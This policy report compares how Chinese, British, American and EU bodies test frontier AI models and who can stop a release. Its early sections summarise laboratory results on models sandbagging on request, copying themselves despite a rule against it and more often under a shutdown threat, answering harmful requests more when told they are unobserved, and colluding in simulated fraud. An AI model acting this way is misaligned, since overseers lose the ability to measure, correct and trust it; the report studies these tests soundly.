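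A second test checked for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose to hide an ability. The laboratory gave each model 200 general-knowledge questions and told it to aim for a particular score, such as 25%. DeepSeek-V3 normally scores 80%. When told to score lower, it missed the target by about 11 points on average.

This is weak evidence of scheming, because the models were following an instruction. A model that ignored the target would have been rated safer for being less obedient. But the ability matters for China's registration system, in which developers test their own models first. A dishonest developer could tell its model to underperform on a test of dangerous skills, and at least some models could do so convincingly.

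### Self-replication and AI research

In the self-replication test, the model runs an online service that is getting more requests than it can handle. The laboratory tells it to get the service working normally again and gives it a manual for the software that manages the computers. The instructions don't mention self-copying, but launching more copies of itself would solve the problem.

Most models did so. Each Claude model launched 20 new copies over ten trials, the two per trial that the task needed. Qwen-2.5-72B launched 66, more than needed in every trial. Adding copies of a busy program is a routine repair in ordinary cloud computing, so the test is better evidence of wastefulness than of a wish to escape. The models also had permission to use the system and didn't have to break into anything.

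The more revealing trials added a rule against using or interfering with the system's resources. Qwen-3-32B, with reasoning off, still copied itself in nine trials out of ten, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. The laboratory nevertheless described Claude's behaviour as conservative because it never made more copies than it needed, though even one copy arguably broke the rule.

The laboratory then told the models that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. For o4-mini, copying rose from two trials in ten to three, which the laboratory took as a sign that the model was more likely to break rules when its survival was at stake. One extra trial could easily be chance. It would take perhaps a hundred trials with the threat and a hundred without it to say anything useful about a difference this small.

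In its test for uncontrolled AI research, the laboratory tells a model either that evaluators are watching or that nobody is, then sends it harmful requests in forms designed to get around its safeguards. The test's name is misleading, since the models do no research in it. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests when told it was being observed and 35% when told it wasn't. Most other models hardly changed, or behaved slightly better when told they were unobserved.

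A rise of 22 points puts DeepSeek-R1 over the laboratory's own yellow line, but the laboratory says in its summary that no model crossed the line for this danger. It seems to have given more weight to a second test, in which models judged the safety of their own answers and were generally stricter when there were signs that they were being observed. Averaging the two tests defeats the purpose of an early warning, because the testing was meant to find models that behave worse when they appear to be unobserved. Averaging might be defensible for a ranking.

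DeepSeek-R1 also stood out in a simulation of fraud on a social network, where ten malicious agents tried to cheat 100 ordinary ones. Agents running on R1 defrauded 41% of their targets when they could work together and 17% when they couldn't. The laboratory set no yellow line for this kind of collusion, reasoning that the danger depends too much on the society around the model.

### The 2026 update

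On 15 February 2026 the laboratory released version 1.5 of its risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 13 newer models. Eight are Chinese and come from six companies, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot, whereas the Chinese models the laboratory tested in 2025 all came from Alibaba or DeepSeek. The new version includes no DeepSeek models, which is unfortunate given R1's results.

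Liu and colleagues expanded PACEbench from 15 tasks to 32. On the CyBench puzzles, the models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but still failed those that needed long planning and had trouble recovering from mistakes.

In the most useful new experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest about unrelated subjects if only 1% to 5% of the examples used to adjust it were bad. A company that adapts an open-weight model with carelessly chosen data could therefore make it less honest without noticing. China's registration standard allows up to 4% of a hand-checked sample of training data to fail. The two figures measure different kinds of bad data, so they don't show that the standard is too lax, but they suggest that someone should test whether it is.

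The update also covered agents that change as they work, by remembering what succeeded and building their own tools. Some picked up unsafe shortcuts this way, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents running on OpenClaw that spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, didn't seem to become less safe. The laboratory also developed a training method that cut the shifts in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62%.

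The new tests leave out biology and chemistry. Three of the 36 people credited with the 2025 work were from Concordia AI, which ran the biology and chemistry tests that year, and none of them is among the update's 21 authors. The simplest explanation is that the laboratory has few biology testers of its own, though it may have decided that the old question sets had become too easy to be worth repeating.

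### Borrowed tools

The laboratory ran its CyBench, biology and chemistry tests on Inspect, free software from UK AISI. Inspect gives a model its task, lets it use tools inside a sealed-off computer, records what the model does and scores the result. Building an equivalent would take a team of engineers many months.

Most of the test questions were also borrowed. CyBench, MASK and the question sets on hazardous biology are all public, and the laboratory adapted its voting and sandbagging tests from OpenAI's. A Chinese institute that wants to start testing for severe risks can therefore use existing methods, but it needs chips and people who can run the tests and interpret the results. Using common software also makes it easier for Chinese testers and British or American ones to repeat each other's results.

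Personal contacts also help methods spread. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and chair of TC260's AI group, sits on the steering committee of an international statement of research priorities, as do Brian Tse of Concordia AI and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists them as taking part in a personal capacity (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

Borrowing tests works less well for the most dangerous subjects. Scientists don't publish the best questions about making a virus more infectious, because the questions could help an attacker. An institute needs its own specialists to write them or a partner willing to share them. Public tests also stop being useful once every model can beat the experts, as happened with the questions on hazardous biology.

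Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own testing tools. OpenCompass, its general testing platform, measured the 18 models' ability in coding, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The laboratory used these scores to check whether more capable models were also more dangerous, and found that they generally were for hacking and fraud. The requests in the test of behaviour without monitoring came from SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful questions and attacks from 2024. Jing Shao, one of the risk analysis's two technical leads, co-wrote it. FLAMES, an older set of deliberately tricky prompts in Chinese, tests a model's values on subjects such as fairness, morality and the law. It is much closer to what regulators ask about than to severe risks.

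### The Beijing institutes

In February 2026 the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance introduced *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), its own test of severe risks, to look for dangers before they cause harm.

The author list shows how an institute founded in 2024 could produce a benchmark so soon. Of the 21 authors, 18 also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that studies brain-inspired AI, and eight are also affiliated with the academy's university. The institute's best-known researcher, Zeng Yi, has five affiliations. Beijing could give an existing team a second name and purpose instead of hiring a new one. This saved time and money, but 18 people with two or more jobs have less time for testing than 18 full-time testers. If their academy laboratory needed them for something else, the institute might have few people left.

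FlagEval, the Beijing Academy of AI's platform, mostly measures ability. The questions about politics and values in its safety category are closer to the registration tests than to Shanghai's work. In September 2025, *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025) evaluated reasoning models on questions in text and images whose answers software can check. The researchers wanted to find out what such models are good and bad at, and hoped the findings would also help others control risks and monitor models' behaviour.

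Automatic checking lets a team test many models often and avoids arguments about whether an answer was good enough. It suits geometry problems but is harder to use for deception, where a correct answer may be part of the deception, or for biological procedures, where testing the advice could require a real laboratory. The FlagEval team has 29 contributors, about as many as Shanghai's, so the Beijing academy probably has enough people to test for severe risks if it prioritizes them.

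### Researchers as testers

People who train models make good testers because they can run experiments that involve training, as well as ask a model questions. The experiment with bad training data, for example, required training models on different mixtures. Researchers also want to publish, so they describe their methods in detail. Readers can therefore find weak points in the Shanghai results, such as the ten-trial experiments, but they cannot examine a CAICT certificate in the same way.

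But pressure to publish something new led the laboratory to change both the models it tested and many of its tasks between 2025 and 2026, so it is difficult to tell whether Chinese models as a group became more dangerous in those seven months. Five of the 36 contributors had already left the team when the 2025 results came out, and only 14 of the 36 are listed as authors on the 2026 update. Some of the others may have moved to other projects at the laboratory, but a regulator would want a steadier team for tests it relied on.

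The laboratory has more computing power than a small university group, but its supply is limited. It ran most of the open-weight models for its ability tests on eight Nvidia A100 chips. For the DeepSeek models and the largest Llama, it used the developers' paid services, where it couldn't control which filters were running. In the self-replication test, it said it used the paid service for DeepSeek because it was short of computing power.

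Timing is a bigger weakness, because the laboratory tested model versions that were already public. The newest OpenAI model in the 2026 update dates from 11 December 2025, about nine weeks before the results appeared. That is fast for a long scientific report, and a company that runs its model on its own computers could still add safeguards at that point. With an open-weight model it is too late, because people will have downloaded copies that nobody can take back.

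### Building models and grading them

Nobody has to act on the laboratory's results. If the laboratory put an Alibaba model in the red zone, Alibaba could keep selling it unless a regulator stepped in. A company that writes its own safety policy at least commits itself to following it, although it can usually change the policy.

Concordia AI has since developed the framework's approach in closer collaboration with a developer. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) set out a way to manage the risks of models that anyone can download. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.AI, the developer formerly called Zhipu, which releases many such models. Z.AI can test its models before release, when it can still withhold them, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory needs permission to test another company's model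 before release. The partnership will be most useful if Z.AI publishes the results and says how it would respond to a bad one.

The only models the laboratory can always test before release are its own, and neither the 2025 analysis nor the 2026 update includes any of them. Leaving them out avoids a conflict of interest, since few people would trust a green rating that a laboratory gave itself. But it also means that readers learn about the dangers of Alibaba's models and not about those of the laboratory's own.

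The conflict of interest remains when a laboratory grades only its rivals. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory or the Beijing academy could choose tests on which their own type of model does well, or set a yellow line where a competitor would cross it. The Shanghai results show no sign of such bias in favor of Chinese models. American models had the worst scores in hacking and persuasion on some tests, but DeepSeek and Alibaba models did worst on others, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the best score for honesty by a wide margin.

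The incentive for bias is stronger in general ability rankings, because a high position on OpenCompass or FlagEval brings a model attention and users. The team that runs a platform also knows its questions better than anyone else. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing academy could address much of this by testing each other's models before release and publishing the results. Both have the staff and most of the tools, and neither would need a new law.

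## Who coordinates the institutes, and who can stop a release

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing academy already belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that would be the obvious body to arrange for them to test each other's models. However, its founders set it up for a different purpose.

### A network that speaks for China

CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Three months earlier, AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union had held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member of the network. DigiChina thought one reason was that China had no institute to send.

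CnAISDA has eight members: CAICT and CCID (which both belong to MIIT), the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing academy, Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. When CnAISDA launched, its website listed ten experts but no director.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They concluded that CnAISDA mainly represented China in international talks and also advised the government. They found no sign that it tested models or had its own staff, research teams or budget.

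The people behind CnAISDA matter more than the network itself. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's top prize, warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if nobody acted. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, did the most to publicise the network's launch, although its website didn't list her. All three work at Tsinghua, which also supplied the network's address and phone number.

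A network suited China partly because several groups had wanted to become the national institute, and the government could include several established institutions instead of choosing one group. During 2024, new institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute.

CCID's membership is harder to explain, because it had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID might provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or argue for economic development among members who worry about safety. The network's name puts "development" before "safety" in Chinese but after it in English.

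It is also unclear which part of the government CnAISDA answers to. Fu said only that it had government support. The document it presented in Paris called for early warnings about AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. CnAISDA can recommend these measures but has no power to carry them out in China.

Its role had changed little by mid-2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of planned talks between the United States and China, still describes it as a network that does no testing of its own. Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate testing in a few of the network's members and give them real authority.

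China has since created a much larger international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It launched WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Unlike CnAISDA, which is made up of institutes, WAICO has governments as members. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of essays by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues on that month's World AI Conference, describes WAICO's main work as training and infrastructure for developing countries and mentions no formal link with CnAISDA.

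CnAISDA and WAICO could still work together. In its Paris document, CnAISDA asked leading AI countries to help others build platforms for safety testing, and its members could train the testers. WAICO may also take over some of CnAISDA's work representing China, especially to poorer countries. But neither organisation would gain any power over a release by Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Two benchmarks under one ministry

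In July 2026, five months after CAICT released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build a new one. According to Chen, the centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex safety needs and that the industry needed a standard testing platform to help it comply with the rules.

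This looks like a criticism of CAICT, though Chen's account of the notice doesn't mention CAICT. The centre may instead have wanted a test that suited its own customers, or a share of a growing market.

The centre plans to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will use stress tests, human checks and fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs to see what goes wrong. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654, the registration standard, also lists 31 risks, so the centre probably took its list from there. If it did, the new benchmark will help companies prepare for registration but add little on biological weapons or loss of control, two risks that CAICT has at least put on its own list.

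MIIT could benefit from having two testers. If CAICT gave a model a good score and the centre gave it a bad one, officials would know to look more closely. But a company that can choose between two voluntary tests may choose the easier one and advertise the result.

The two benchmarks are evidence of competition within MIIT. Ministries compete with each other more over who writes the rules. The CAC has TC260, for example, and MIIT has its own committee for AI standards. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", because agencies pursue overlapping aims and check one another's power.

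The agencies also answer to different leaders. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission above the CAC. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees MIIT, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for economic planning and science. If the CAC wanted to delay a model that MIIT considered important to industry, someone near the top of the Party might have to settle the dispute.

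### From a bad result to a delayed release

The table shows the main powers that Asia Society and official announcements describe. The last column is partly inference, because no Chinese ministry is publicly known to have stopped a model over a severe risk.

| Body | Main responsibility | What it could do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, algorithms and data | Refuse to register a public service |
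| MIIT | Industrial policy and technical standards | Put pressure on the developer; change industry standards |
| Ministry of Public Security | Network security and cybercrime | Act against insecure systems or criminal use |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and state security | Warn the leadership about a threat |
| Ministry of Commerce | Technology exports | Stop or delay the transfer of a listed technology abroad |
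| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and investment | Intervene when a case involves strategic technology |

Graylin and colleagues report little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal power to demand another developer's model before release. If a new Alibaba model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the laboratory would therefore probably find out only after its release.

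The laboratory could tell the Shanghai government, which funds it, or the members of TC260's AI group, which its director chairs. CAICT would more naturally tell MIIT, and CNCERT would tell the CAC. The CAC may be the best place to send an urgent warning, because Asia Society expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the top leadership quickly through Cai.

But the CAC mainly regulates content, and people close to the regulators told Graylin that the misuse of AI for biological or chemical weapons got comparatively little attention. Asia Society also found no sign that China's testing institutes had built close ties with biosecurity experts, so an official who received the laboratory's report would first have to find someone able to judge it.

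If the official took the warning seriously, the CAC could use the 2023 Interim Measures to refuse registration, which would keep Alibaba from offering the chatbot to the Chinese public. Refusal might not stop Alibaba from posting the weights on a foreign website, because the measures regulate services and a downloadable file is not clearly a service.

Officials may not need a specific law to stop a release, however. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials had met big technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The state also owns part of DeepSeek, Graylin writes, and central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups. A phone call from a ministry could delay a model faster than a formal order, but nobody clearly has a duty to make the call.

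In July 2024 Party leaders set a goal of establishing AI safety supervision, and in April 2025 the Politburo discussed systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. More than a year later, Asia Society still found no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

### Two weeks in August

On 14 August 2026 the developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

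Z.ai had good reason to be careful. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both by a wider margin at turning flaws into working attacks, but was much better at this than GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 exploitation tasks when given up to six hours for each, while GLM-5.2 completed 39.

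Both versions use the same base model, so all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected, even though it had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks. A regulator who had approved GLM-5.2 and assumed that another model with the same base was equally safe would have been badly wrong.

Public evidence suggests that Z.ai itself decided to delay the release. Axios and the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* both attribute the delay to the company and mention no regulator. The newsletter says Z.ai "opted" to wait for two weeks of evaluation with vetted partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. If a regulator had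 an established procedure for ordering such delays, there would probably have been earlier cases.

Officials may still have pressured Z.ai privately. They had discussed restrictions with big developers only weeks before, and Z.ai would have had little reason to publicise an instruction. But Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, and a regulator worried about the model would more likely have made its release depend on the test results.

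The fixed period also suggests that Z.ai was preparing to release the model more than deciding whether to release it. Its protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai could not rely on any of these once people had the weights, and it acknowledged that it could not control how they modified or used the model.

The weights are now public, and Z.ai's Hugging Face page shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month. The delay may still have helped, because security partners had two weeks to look for flaws in important software before attackers got the same tool. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. CAICT or CNCERT could have used the time to run their own tests, but neither Axios nor the newsletter mentions a state institute among the partners.

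### New rules on agents and exports

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

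These duties concern how developers build and run agents. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside testers and include a role for outside experts in auditing open models, but AsiaOne describes no duty to pass an independent test before release. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still be the only judge of whether its emergency controls worked. A broader AI law could change this, and in August a Chinese foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research on one.

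Export controls have moved faster. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, as GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models caught up with the best American ones, policy analysts warned that regulation of open-weight models might soon change. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 of them involve AI.

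The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would require companies to get a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes another proposed ban, on the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

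Most open-weight releases would face little delay. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, companies that open-source AI technology would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid interface, because the commerce ministry doesn't count this as exporting the model's technology. WAICO members would get easier terms for technology they needed for training and cooperation.

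Under these rules, Z.ai would probably have had to apply for a licence for GLM-5.3 and could then have published the weights on schedule. The result might have been different if officials had decided that the weights themselves were a technology for generating malicious code, since automatic licences cover only restricted exports, not banned ones. A general model that can write both accounting software and malware doesn't clearly belong in either category.

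The ministries also introduced registration before export as a temporary measure, alongside a comment period that ran until 15 November. Registration could give officials earlier notice of a risky transfer. But Xinhua does not mention a safety test as part of the process, so the testing institutes would have a role only if officials asked for their advice.

In July, leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing weights. Graylin offered three possible explanations for why this conflicted with press reports: the laboratories didn't know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions under discussion were narrower than a general ban on open weights. The October draft fits the last explanation best.

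### Many testers, or nobody in charge

In his essay on safety testing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo sees a useful division of labour among the overlapping institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the technical infrastructure for testing, while Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work out which risks matter and how international standards should treat them. China has also used overlapping institutions to develop semiconductors and quantum technology, so Triolo considers the arrangement normal for its government.

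With several testers, other institutes can also catch what one misses. When Shanghai AI Laboratory left DeepSeek's models and the biology tests out of its 2026 update, other institutes could still cover both. Competition gives each institute a reason to look for what its rivals have missed. But having many institutes helps less than it might, because many of them use the same public question sets and have to wait for the same public releases.

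Asia Society is more worried about what happens after the test. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand the models lack power and those in power lack the skills to evaluate them. When an issue touches many agencies' work, each can claim a role without having to take responsibility. Asia Society finds a similar gap in the United States, so the problem is not unique to China's use of state-affiliated institutes.

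Triolo partly agrees, writing that China still has to combine its institutes' strengths into a trusted national capacity for independent testing. His more hopeful account relies heavily on a conference where the institutes presented their own work. Those presentations are good evidence that the institutes' tools and ideas have improved, but little evidence of how they would cooperate if a result embarrassed a major company.

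Asia Society's criticism is the more serious one for severe risks. Several institutes are more likely than one to notice a dangerous model, but three warnings sent to three ministries could still lead to no decision. The State Council could fix much of this by naming one office to receive every warning about a severe risk, giving it the power to delay a release, and requiring it to answer the institute in writing within a few days. This would not require merging the institutes or ending their competition.

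## How the British, American and European bodies hire and gain access to models

Britain and the United States have each given one office the main job of testing advanced AI models, but neither office can stop a release. The European Union first passed a law that lets its AI Office, part of the European Commission, demand access to a model, and then had to find people who could test models.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
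|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 to 250 staff in the first half of 2026, over 100 of them technical | A smaller team in a standards agency, with help from security agencies and nuclear laboratories | About 140 posts planned in 2024, many of them not technical |
| Methods | Its own tests and software, partly public | Its own tests, plus a classified hacking benchmark in preparation | Partly bought from contractors |
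| Money and computing power | £360 million, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million in 2026 | About €9 million for outside help, put out to tender in 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal power since August 2026 |
| Authority | Advises | Advises | Can fine a developer or have a model withdrawn |

### A start-up inside a ministry

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the government had decided to replace that department with a new one. AISI says its structure lets it "operate like a startup". It has hired heavily from companies and universities, and says its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University.

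The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 100, out of about 200 staff in total, according to the AI Security Institute's job advert *Director AISI*. Three months earlier, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advert that still used the old name, had put the total at around 250. The difference probably doesn't mean that 50 people left, since both figures are rounded and one may include people on loan from other organisations. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which probably counts only technical staff.

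Technical salaries have two parts, a base close to ordinary civil-service pay and a "technical allowance". The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert from August 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Total pay | Base | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
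| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

At level 7 the allowance is nearly half the salary. The government pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base only, so it can raise an engineer's pay through the allowance without raising its pension bill. The scale also lets a specialist earn more than a manager. The June advert for the institute's next director listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500, so a level 7 specialist could earn £45,000 more than a director starting at the bottom of that range.

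These salaries are far below what AI companies offer. The top rate of £145,000 is about $195,000, and The Star reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Some call their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay for their whole career.

### Hiring without an open competition

The British civil service must normally hire through open competition. Top AI researchers are used to much faster hiring, often starting work about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission regulates civil-service hiring and can make exceptions to the competition requirement.

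In 2024 the institute asked the commission for help, and the two tried out "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without asking the commission about each person. In return, the institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, report whom it had hired, and let the commission monitor the results. The commission was satisfied enough to raise the number of exceptions and offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

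The jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute hired this way, on senior pay and for 24 months each, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They include the heads of testing and alignment, an information security chief and several software engineers. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and people whose names the government keeps confidential, so the institute probably made more than 15 such appointments in that time.

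In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, describes some other civil-service habits that were harder to escape. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Hiding candidates' names, meant to make recruitment fairer, can make it harder to spot someone well known in a tiny field. Security clearance is slow, and experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings. Under the August advert, applicants normally need five years' residence, although the institute may consider people of any nationality.

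A Chinese academy short of permanent posts can also hire on fixed-term contracts, but it has less freedom over pay. The British institute can nearly double a specialist's base salary, while a Chinese academy normally has to keep its total performance pay within an approved limit.

### Money, chips and methods

The institute has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star, though it is unclear how many years this must cover. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026 as part of its annual budget. If 200 employees cost £150,000 each, including pensions and office space, the institute would spend £30 million a year on staff. Even if the original £360 million had to cover five years, more than half would be left for computing, grants and other expenses.

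The institute promises recruits "ample compute", and the government gave it priority on new public AI supercomputers when it was founded. Its operations team negotiates with other departments for buildings, computers and permission to use software. This work matters because a researcher who waits two months for approval to install a program can't test a model in the two weeks before its release.

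The institute set out its testing process in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024. It planned three levels of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result at one level leads to the next:

- **Light.** Software asks the questions and marks the answers. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report.
- **Standard.** Testers try by hand to get the best performance out of the model and look for new ways round its safeguards. This takes one to two weeks.
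- **Elevated.** Outside or in-house experts attack the model at length, and researchers may measure how much it helps people compared with existing tools such as a web search. This can take several weeks.

The institute called these levels an "ideal end state", so it may not have followed them for every model. CAICT's study of coding models didn't include the kind of comparison planned for the elevated level. The British institute also uses separate tasks for drawing out a model's abilities and for scoring it. China's registration standard doesn't appear to require this separation, without which a model can look more capable than it is.

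The British testers also claimed less for a good result than CAICT, which issues certificates. They wrote that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

By 2026 the institute had much harder tests than in 2024. The Star describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The institute's specialists in breaking safeguards took only about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, then told OpenAI so that it could try to fix the problem.

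But the testers don't learn how a company trained its model, so they have to infer a lot from the model's behaviour. They also share much of their research only with certain companies and parts of government. This is sensible for dangerous information, such as how to make anthrax, but it means outsiders can check only some of the institute's work. The same is true of CAICT's work.

### Access by goodwill

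The British and American institutes ran their first joint test in 2024. The two governments had signed a cooperation agreement in April, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute early access to their models. The institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, although no law required Anthropic to take part. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. They published the results in November.

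UK AISI still relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model, and that giving it this power would take an act of Parliament.

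Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 the member of Parliament Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Dodds pointed out that the institute's early tests had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The institute mainly tests for other dangers, so this is weak evidence against its methods. Dodds's argument is stronger as a point about the institute's power, because Grok's developer could have released the model even if the testers had found the problem. The minister promised only to continue conversations on policy.

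Four months later, UK AISI lost access because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the British testers its Mythos 5.1 model.

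The official also described this as the policy for "every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with Britain gaining access to Mythos in April. The policy may have been new, or the government may have made an exception.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the first newspaper report of the request and the report of its reversal, so the actual interruption may have been longer. Seventeen days would have been enough for the institute to run its standard tests on a new model.

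A British law requiring access would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make a company submit a model before offering it in Britain. But if the American government forbade the company to share the model, the company would probably delay the British release, and the institute would still lack access to a model that Americans were already using. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, avoid this problem.

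### A small centre in a measurement agency

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards since 1901. In this respect it looks more like CAICT than like its British counterpart. The American and Chinese governments both assigned AI testing to an old technical body that already had laboratories and worked regularly with industry.

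American law caps pay for most career federal employees at just under $200,000 in 2026. This is almost the same as the British institute's top technical salary, so the cap alone doesn't explain why the British team is bigger. But a salary at that level is probably less competitive in the United States, where the best-paying AI companies are and where a tester might be able to join one without moving house.

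CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Star. If each employee costs $250,000 in pay, benefits and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Spread over five years, the British institute's £360 million would come to about $96 million a year, nearly ten times as much. CAISI is doing a similar job with far less money, though it may get some of its computers and support staff from NIST.

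Asia Society nevertheless judges that the American body has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the American government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, and its testers have worked closely with the companies' staff. Asia Society found no sign of similarly close contact between Chinese developers and the institutes in CnAISDA.

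CAISI can give advice after a test, but it cannot license a model or delay its release. All five agreements are voluntary, but they are valuable to the government, which would otherwise have to rely on the companies' own reports about their models.

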